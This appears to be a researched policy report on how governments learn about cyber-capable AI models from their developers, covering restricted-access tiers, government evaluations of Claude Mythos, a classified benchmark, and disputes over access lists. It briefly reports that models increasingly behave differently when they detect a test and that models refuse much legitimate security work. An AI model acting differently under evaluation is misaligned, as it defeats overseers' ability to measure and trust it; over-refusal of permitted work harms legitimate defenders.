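# How governments learn about cyber-capable AI models from the companies that build them

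## What governments need to know, and why developers know it first

Cyber-capable models are AI models that can find or exploit software flaws, or carry out multi-step intrusions, at a level that matters for national security. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies, build several of the strongest, and since early 2026 both have limited who may use the versions best suited to hacking. Governments care about these models for two reasons. A hostile state or criminal group that got hold of one could use it to attack critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and telecommunications. The people who run those systems could also use one to find flaws before an attacker does. But the companies train and test the models in private, choose the early users and keep the records of what those users do, so an official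 making a decision about a model usually has to start by asking the company that built it.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to release generally. Anthropic reported that over the previous few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws for which the software's maintainer has no patch yet), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had existed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Many partner firms had already had the model for several weeks. Anthropic had also briefed the Commerce Department, the cyber-defence agency CISA and other senior officials before the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster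 than regulators can agree*. These briefings were voluntary, and an agency learns much less from a briefing than it could by testing the model itself.

### Five kinds of information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that policymakers cannot set sensible aims for regulating a technology without knowing how it works and who uses it. For cyber-capable models, they need five kinds of information.

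| Information | Who holds it first | Government decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | The developer, from internal tests | Whether to seek limits on a release, and how urgently to warn infrastructure operators |
| Who has access | The developer for organisations; the customer's administrators for individual users | Which essential operators still lack the model, and whether a foreign intelligence service could reach it |
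| How customers use it | The customer, then the developer as far as its logs go | Whether the conditions of access work or need tightening |
| What incidents have occurred | Whoever notices: developer, customer, supplier, victim or journalist | Whether to press for a suspension, alert possible victims or open an investigation |
| Which vulnerabilities it has found | Whoever ran the scan | Which systems to patch first, and when to issue a warning |

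Developers are most clearly ahead of governments in knowing what a model can do. A government institute can run its own tests, but if the model is closed, it can test only what the company lets it use.

Developers can have a large lead in knowing about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported in its first *Project Glasswing* (2026) update, on 22 May, that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had itself scanned widely used open-source software and told maintainers about an estimated 530 such flaws, 75 of which had patches. The company and its contractors knew of another 827 confirmed flaws that they had not yet reported to maintainers.

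Incidents are different, because the developer may itself learn of them late. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through one of its outside vendors.

Several public bodies need this information for different jobs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US civilian agency that helps infrastructure operators defend themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director also decides which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce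 Department, tests models under agreements with developers. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates the agencies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they access Mythos through the institute. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access when Anthropic expanded its programme in June.

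Departments responsible for a single sector also have reason to know about these models. The US Department of Energy is responsible for safeguarding the electric grid, and the Treasury is responsible for safeguarding the financial system. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) attributed their interest in the model to these duties, because they could use it to find out which companies and local governments were vulnerable to attack and help them prepare.

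### Hidden facts and hidden actions

Economists call this an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not know and cannot easily check. It has two standard forms. A hidden fact is already true when the parties deal with each other, like the condition of a used car when it is sold. A hidden action is something one party does afterwards, out of the other's sight, like how a motorist drives once insured.

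When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89 per cent of 198 cases. It did not report how often the unfiltered model flagged sound code as broken. Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out this omission within days, in an essay republished on Schneier on Security as *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. The false-alarm rate matters because if a model produces thousands of false findings, skilled people still have to pick out the real ones, which makes the model less useful to both attackers and defenders.

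The May update supplied part of the answer. The model had rated 6,202 open-source flaws as high or critical. Assessors, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found 90.6 per cent to be real. They confirmed 62.4 per cent as high or critical, so more than a third were either not real or less serious than the model had estimated. That is a respectable result, but the checks covered only 28 per cent of the flaws, and readers cannot tell from the update whether that share was representative. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that the company was withholding the details. Anthropic had given good reasons for both (patching takes time, and publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers), but outsiders can still check little more than before.

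What an approved customer does with a model is a hidden action, which even the developer may not see. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) acknowledges that when customers reach the company's models through another firm's platform, OpenAI may have a less direct view of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. A government that relies on OpenAI's account of such a customer has a less direct view still. One good test can establish a hidden fact about a model, at least for that version, but monitoring hidden actions requires someone to keep and read records for as long as the access lasts.

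The broadest official account of the problem is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They treat information asymmetry as one of four obstacles to managing AI risk, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how the model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the evidence because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The companies also run more capable systems internally than they offer the public. Several jurisdictions have begun to require transparency and incident reports, but Bengio and colleagues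 say it is too early to know how useful these measures will be.

Their report came out in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview, and its main example of what developers don't disclose is training data. Its remark about internal systems matters more to officials worried about cyberattacks, because the model they should worry about most may be one that no customer has used. Even a company that answers every question honestly can be wrong. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, as Bengio and colleagues stress, and models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test.

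### How a restricted-access programme works

In a restricted-access programme, a developer offers a strong model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to organisations and people it has vetted. These programmes generate much of the information that governments want. The developer checks who applicants are, binds them to terms of use, logs their activity, and usually sorts customers into tiers, so that those who have proved more about themselves can do riskier work.

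Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with a group of organisations it had chosen. It named eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that it did not name. Members were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

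OpenAI had instead started with identity checks for people who apply. A request to find vulnerabilities in code reads the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker, so models refuse a good deal of legitimate security work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, described how OpenAI would relax these refusals for users who had verified their identity, keep automated monitors running for signs of abuse, and reserve the most permissive models for a small number of invited users. By mid-April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tiers.

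Both schemes changed a good deal over the year. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Ten days later a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5, the successor model, for every user. The government then let it restore access for more than 100 American organisations, according to Reuters reporting carried by the Ukrainian site LB.ua in *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026). In August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another route to the model, through security products that run it in the background and give the user only a result, such as a suggested patch. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted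 new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI split its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers the same month. In October Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into the top tier of its own three-tier scheme.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak describe the rules as of late 2026. Penetration testing, which appears in several tiers, means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

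| Tier | Who may apply | Typical work | Checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Identity or business verification; no default cap on users |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Background checks, company-controlled devices; up to 75 users |
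| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Offensive testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Individuals need an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Stronger verification; separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

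Both companies allow customers to test only systems that the customers own or have permission to test, and both require separate approval before a customer can build the access into services for others. Anthropic also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and physical damage. It requires customers to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. OpenAI's approval does not include an exemption from data retention.

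So the developer ends up with a fairly detailed file that includes a legal name, a registration number, a description of the team's work, and usually a log, but the file has gaps. Applicants attest to many of their own security controls. Once Anthropic has approved an organisation, its administrators can add people without a new application, though in the two upper tiers they can add only members of the team named in the original application. Customers of a security product that runs Mythos in the background never apply to the programme. An official with the list of approved organisations would therefore still not know everyone who can query the model. The US government has its own source of information at the top tier because it takes part in the review, which other governments do not.

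### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private, but most of these are stronger reasons to withhold it from the public than from a government.

Developers may object that naming customers to governments would breach confidentiality. A bank, for example, may not want its rivals or depositors to know that it is looking for vulnerabilities in its own software. Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Yet customers will often agree to be named publicly. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 participants, including Bank of America, Citi and Goldman Sachs. A duty of confidentiality can also allow disclosure to officials. When OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6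 in June at the US government's request, it limited the model to vetted partners whose details had been shared with the authorities, LB.ua reported. The objection still has some force where the customer is foreign, or where the agency that wants the name also regulates the customer and might punish it for what the scans find.

Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding little of what governments need to know. Bengio and colleagues accept intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security as legitimate reasons for withholding training data, though they warn that nondisclosure can also hide bad practice. But the decisions in the first table mostly depend on test results, names, logs and incident reports, and few depend on how a company trained its model. A developer could share nearly all of that information without revealing its methods. A testing body can examine the exceptions,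 such as how the filters that block dangerous requests work, under an agreement.

An access list could also become a list of targets. Anyone seeking unauthorised access to a restricted model would benefit from knowing whose accounts can open it, and the reported entry through an Anthropic vendor suggests that the weak point may well be outside the developer's own organisation. This is a fair argument against publishing the full list, though it is weaker coming from companies that have publicised their most prominent members. As an argument against sharing the list with a government, it amounts to the risk that officials will lose their copy, which is a reason to require careful storage.

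Details of unpatched vulnerabilities are the hardest case. The industry's convention is to keep a flaw private for 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch is released, whichever comes first, so that users have time to update. There is little serious support for giving the public the details earlier. A defensive agency such as CISA could make good use of early notice. But the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, so a software maintainer abroad has reason to ask whether it would use an early report for defense or attack.

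Developers may also be reluctant to share customer lists because a government that knows who the customers are can start choosing them. After the June restrictions, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called extensive safety testing reasonable but added, in a post that DW quoted, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." He had some grounds for concern, since the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan in the spring to give roughly 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model. It did so partly because it feared they would use up computing power the government wanted for itself, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. This is a good reason to set legal limits on what officials may do with an access list, but a poor one for withholding the list, because officials can't tell which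 hospitals and utilities have been left out unless they know who has access.

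## Finding out what a model can do

Officials who want more than a company's own account of a model can use a pre-deployment evaluation, in which government staff test the model before its release. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, test models that companies hand over voluntarily. The developer therefore affects the result at every step, starting with whether the government knows the model exists.

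### How an evaluation proceeds

Officials usually learn of an unreleased model from its developer, because a model in training leaves little trace outside the company. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps disclosure voluntary. It tells agencies to design a framework through which developers can ask whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model, and it sets no penalty for not asking. Some companies do come forward, including Google, which said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

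The two sides then agree terms. CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover testing after release, allow work in classified settings, and let experts from other agencies take part. NIST did not name the models or say how long testers had with each, so the figure is better evidence that companies cooperate often than that they reveal a lot.

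Microsoft and CAISI will also develop shared datasets and procedures for testing the company's models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. A small institute benefits from that help, but a developer that helps build a test also knows what is in it.

Under the executive order's framework, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, the organisations chosen to receive it early. Since 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer a week and still be within the order. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

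Next, the developer supplies a version of the model. A version built for public release refuses many requests for help with hacking. A tester learns something about the safeguards from these refusals, but little about what the model could do without them, which matters because an attacker might steal the model or get around its refusals. NIST reported that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Since they may not always do so, readers of a test result need to know which kind of version was tested. Ideally the institute would test both kinds, because the release version shows what ordinary customers can get the model to do.

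The institute chooses its own tests, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can limit how much testers use it. Testers also need a record of what the model did during each test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the testing of AI agents, told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that evaluators who check only the final result can miss serious mistakes in the steps that led to it.

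After the tests, the institute reports to the developer, which decides whether to change the model. NIST describes the resulting improvements as voluntary. The government has more influence over what the public learns. UK AISI has published detailed results for several models. CAISI used to publish reports too. In June, administration officials told it to pause them while agencies carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo relayed. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing results within government. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded to the Journal only in general terms, saying that numerous agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

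### Whether CAISI can do the job

The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Staff had left. One director was hired in April and lost the job within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials said the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics or the industry's wishes influence CAISI's findings.

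A small budget also limits how much computing power an institute can buy. This matters especially for hacking tests, because models get further the longer they run. If the developer pays for the computing instead, it gains some influence over how thorough the test is.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned. A White House official had earlier said that three senior CAISI officials were moving to the White House because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also asked policymakers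 to give it more funding and support. The complaint about resources remains unanswered, although CAISI no longer has to do all of the government's testing because the NSA has a part in the new framework.

### Reading the British results

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are the best public example of what a government evaluation can establish. The institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had done so in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to succeed. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

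In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so the success rate had apparently doubled in a month.

Ten attempts is a small sample, however. A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For a success rate p over n attempts, the 95 per cent interval is

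(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

Three successes in ten give a range of about 11 to 60 per cent, and six in ten give about 31 to 83 per cent. The formula treats the attempts as independent, like repeated tosses of one coin. Overlapping ranges like these can still come from different success rates, so it helps to compare the two results directly. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The institute would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent. It allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so 42 attempts could use more than four billion.

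An official can still conclude that Mythos Preview can carry out the whole attack without human help, since a single completed run would have been enough to show that. A low success rate is also not very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Even at 11 per cent, the bottom of the April range, ten independent attempts would have about a 69 per cent chance of at least one success.

These figures alone do not show that the May version was better, let alone twice as good, but results from the institute's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, are evidence that it was better. Cooling Tower involves operational technology, the hardware and software that controls physical processes such as pumps and turbines. The April version never completed it, and the May version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version's failure is little evidence of how it would perform on industrial systems, because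 it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network.

The intervals also cover only chance variation between attempts on one network, not the differences between that network and real ones. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks once inside, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. An official could put that conclusion in a briefing almost word for word, and could add that neither post states whether the versions tested had their safeguards removed.

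Results like these go out of date quickly. In February the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. On the institute's set of shorter tasks, Mythos succeeded every time at all six that take an expert eight hours or more, so the institute can no longer use those tasks to measure how much better a new model is. It is building harder tests with active defences. It also concluded that a model's abilities can jump between versions without any new release. Testers whose agreement gives them access only when a company launches a new model would miss such a jump.

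### A benchmark nobody outside can see

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Section 3(a) of the White House's order directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with other agencies, to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Before deciding whether a model has reached that threshold, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

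The public knows little else about the process. The administration has not published the tasks or the threshold, or said which models it expects to qualify. The White House has also withheld the voluntary framework through which companies submit models, though the order does not require it to be secret. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

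One reason to hide the tasks is that a detailed set of offensive tests could help attackers judge and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out. Secrecy also makes the results more reliable. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks with CAISI, says that models learn the answers to widely distributed tests. A classified test, unlike a public one, can also include software flaws that the government knows about but has not disclosed.

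Secrecy prevents outsiders from catching mistakes. The arithmetic on Mythos above depends on figures that UK AISI chose to publish. Had it announced only that the model passed a secret threshold, nobody outside could have known that the result rested on ten attempts against an undefended network. Campus Technology notes that customers won't know what a model had to do to pass or how it compares with another, and that smaller developers may not know when the framework applies to them. In a post that Forlini quoted, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified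 annex if necessary.

The security argument for secrecy is strong for the tasks and reasonable for the threshold, since a company that knew the exact line could tune a model to fall just short of it. The argument is weak for the version tested, the state of its safeguards, the number of attempts and the margin of error, because an attacker would learn almost nothing useful from them. An evaluator can describe a test without revealing its tasks. For its chemistry benchmark with CAISI, Scale kept the 600 questions private but disclosed how many there were, who wrote and reviewed them, and how well roughly 30 models had done. The NSA could publish a similar summary and let outside experts with security clearances examine the parts that have to stay secret.

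### What governments can add to a model

Governments also have information that AI companies lack. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the term "asset gain" for the extra capability a model acquires when someone combines it with resources that its developer and testers never had. The paper's examples include government expertise, classified data such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities, and simulated networks that only a government can use. An intelligence agency that gave a model its private collection of unpatched flaws might break into systems that the model could not enter in the developer's tests.

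Nobody outside government can say how large this gain is. Goemans and colleagues call it very hard to estimate because the resources are secret, and they warn that results from one agency's resources may not apply to another's. To show that it could be large, they cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. That research did not measure classified cyber data, so it only suggests that a large gain is possible.

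A developer's report on its model can therefore be accurate and still understate what a government could do with it. Officials should worry about this for defensive reasons too, because a rival state that stole the model could combine it with its own secrets. The developer needs some idea of the risk to decide how tightly to guard the model, but an agency that explained the result in full might reveal which flaws it was keeping secret. Under section 3(a), officials decide how much to share. They could tell the company roughly how much better the model does with government resources, without naming them.

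### Senator Warner's claim

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate banking hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that Rudd had told Warner this in a private briefing, and that Warner was using the remark to argue for faster testing of models before release.

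Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explained that government testers had been probing their own networks with permission. The Economist quoted Warner accurately, but social media users turned the quotation into a story that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said that reading the line literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. If he was right, the test measured the model and the NSA's resources together, and readers couldn't tell from the headline how much each contributed.

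The details also changed as others repeated the story. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* called Warner "another witness" to the model's abilities, though he was passing on what Rudd had told him. Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* identified the model as Mythos 5 and changed "our classified systems" to the NSA's own systems.

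Most importantly, "broke into" may overstate what Mythos did. According to Capacity, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Finding a flaw is often only the start of an intrusion, so the official was describing a much smaller feat than Warner had. The official is anonymous, Warner's account is second-hand, and the public has no test report to settle the matter. The Next Web (2026) argued that the underlying capability was not in dispute, because UK AISI had also found Mythos much stronger at hacking than earlier models. But UK AISI tested it on networks without defenders and expressly declined to say how it would do against well-defended ones, so its results can't confirm a claim about classified systems.

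In both accounts, authorised testers used Mythos on sensitive government systems and it found something within hours. That is reason enough for an official to ask the NSA for the test report. The report should show which version the testers used, how many systems they tried, what access they started with, what "broke into" meant in each case, and how much of the work their own tools and staff did.

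## Finding out who has access

Officials can test how much damage a cyber-capable model could do, but to learn who could do it they need an access list, the record of which organisations, and ideally which people, may use a restricted model and on what terms. The developer draws up this list, so officials depend on the developer here too. In the spring of 2026 the White House approved a list of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos, then reportedly learned that about 50 others also had it.

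### What "who" can mean

Most customers for a restricted model are organisations, and a list of organisations is the easiest kind to keep. Officials can use it to see which utilities or hospitals lack access, and to look for names that other parts of government already distrust. But they can learn little from a name alone about who owns an organisation, which outside firms it hires, or which countries its employees come from.

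| What the list records | What officials learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting organisations | Which essential operators have the model and which lack it | Who owns them, and who uses the account |
| Parents and subsidiaries | Whether a customer belongs to a group with interests in a rival state | Whether those affiliates can reach the model |
| Contractors | Which outside firms can use a customer's or the developer's accounts | How secure those firms are, and whom they hire in turn |
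| Cloud resellers and their customers | Who uses the model through another company's platform | Who uses the products that those customers build |
| Individual users | Who may log in | Whether somebody else uses the login |
| Users' nationality | Which users are foreign citizens | Whether any user, foreign or American, works for a foreign state |

Company ownership is often public, so officials who have the customers' names can usually look up the owners. They can't look up a customer's contractors or individual users, because only the customer, and sometimes the developer, knows who they are. Even a complete list of a developer's direct customers could omit hundreds of companies that get access through a single cloud reseller.

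Nationality is hard to establish for a product with many users. In June the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for any foreign national anywhere, including people living in the United States, as Just Security noted. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that this would have barred some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not easily tell American users from foreign ones at scale, according to S&P Global. The problem was much bigger because Fable 5 was on general release. Anthropic could probably have collected the citizenship of everyone using Mythos at a few hundred vetted organisations, but a list of those organisations would not have included that information.

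The finer levels of detail also take more work to maintain, because staff change more often than organisations' names do. If each of 200 organisations had 75 users, the cap in the middle tier of the scheme Anthropic announced in October, the list would hold personal data on 15,000 people, and some entries would always be out of date.

### From about 50 organisations to about 200

Project Glasswing began in April with roughly 50 organisations, eleven of which Anthropic named. Later that month the White House opposed adding roughly 70 more, which would have brought the total to around 120, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that officials were worried about capacity as well as security, because David Sacks,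 an AI adviser to the president, and others believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Officials have to know who the 70 are to assess the security risk, but to assess capacity they mainly need an estimate of how much those organisations will use the model.

Anthropic seems to have accepted that the government had some say over who got access. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the company required clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access. The reported condition did not mention private companies abroad, and the later dispute was about such a company.

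The fullest account of what happened next is a Washington Post report of 15 June, which The Spokesman-Review republished as *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*. It relied on two unnamed White House officials and an unnamed person close to Anthropic. One official said that several weeks earlier Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and that officials had reviewed and approved it. By that account, the White House had approved more names than it had objected to in April. The officials did not explain the change.

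Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 more organisations already had access. The officials said the company then took days to name them. Meanwhile, the officials' senior colleagues began to consider using export controls to take the technology back.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 new organisations. It had looked for those where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of its partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to decide whom to defend, but it favours national carriers and large conglomerates, which tend to have business interests in many countries, possibly including China. Officials were screening for foreign ties, so a company that Anthropic selected for its defensive value could easily do badly in their screening.

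The press named some of the newcomers almost at once. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* cited a Financial Times report that they included the software company Okta, Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange and NATO. On 3 June, Financial News' *Anthropic says Mythos will be deployed in 15 countries* (2026) reported that the recipients included Samsung, the chipmaker SK hynix and South Korea's largest wireless carrier, SK Telecom. Digital Today reported that by 4 June SK Telecom had confirmed its membership and said it was testing under strict guidelines.

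The names that Anthropic gave officials late included a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly withdrew the company's access. The Post did not name the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, Wired later identified it as SK Telecom and reported that, shortly after the June expansion, the White House had asked for the withdrawal. If that timing is right, officials may have been waiting for a name that the Korean press had already printed. Searching the news can supplement a developer's list with little effort, though it won't turn up customers who keep quiet about their access.

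### Three accounts of SK Telecom's removal

The administration's claims about the recipient varied in strength. Officials told the Post they suspected ties to China, while Axios' *They screwed us* reported the White House as saying that the recipient had "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party". Two days before the Post's report, Albergotti's source had described suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Readers could easily have taken this to mean a break-in, but the later reports described the organisation as an approved customer. None of these reports includes evidence for the suspicion or cites an official accusing SK Telecom of misusing the model or passing it on.

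SK Telecom denied the connection. In Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, it said that there was no basis for considering it linked with China and that the anonymous claims were unconfirmed. South Korea's other two big carriers also denied any involvement. KT said it had found no such issue, and LG Uplus said it had never applied for Mythos. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각* reported that SK Telecom was the only one of the three to have officially obtained access, so readers in Korea could more or less work out which company it was before Wired named it.

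SK Telecom does little business in China. Tom's Hardware put its 2024 revenue there at about $1.9 million and its staff at seven. It once had larger interests in the country, including a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom and about 6.6 per cent of China Unicom itself, a stake it sold in 2009 for $1.3 billion. Its 2025 filing with the US securities regulator still listed an investment of roughly $17 million in the joint venture. According to Tom's Hardware, the security concern was about the parent company, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors, energy and other industries.

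The problem with this explanation is that SK hynix also belongs to SK Group. It received Mythos in the same expansion, and Tom's Hardware mentions no demand to cut it off. If officials objected to membership of the group, the objection applied to both companies. If they were worried about something in SK Telecom's own network, they have not said what. Equipment from the Chinese company Huawei would not distinguish SK Telecom from the other Korean carriers, since all three reportedly use it in their wired networks, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Officials who reject a customer because of its owners need to say which affiliate worries them and how it might reach the model. Otherwise the developer can't tell which of its other customers have the same problem.

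Anthropic's account comes mostly from people close to the company. One told the Post that Anthropic had not withheld a partner's name and had shared it with "national security partners". This account and the officials' could both be true if Anthropic told one agency and that agency did not tell the White House staff who were reviewing the list. That is a guess, since neither side has said which office received the name or when.

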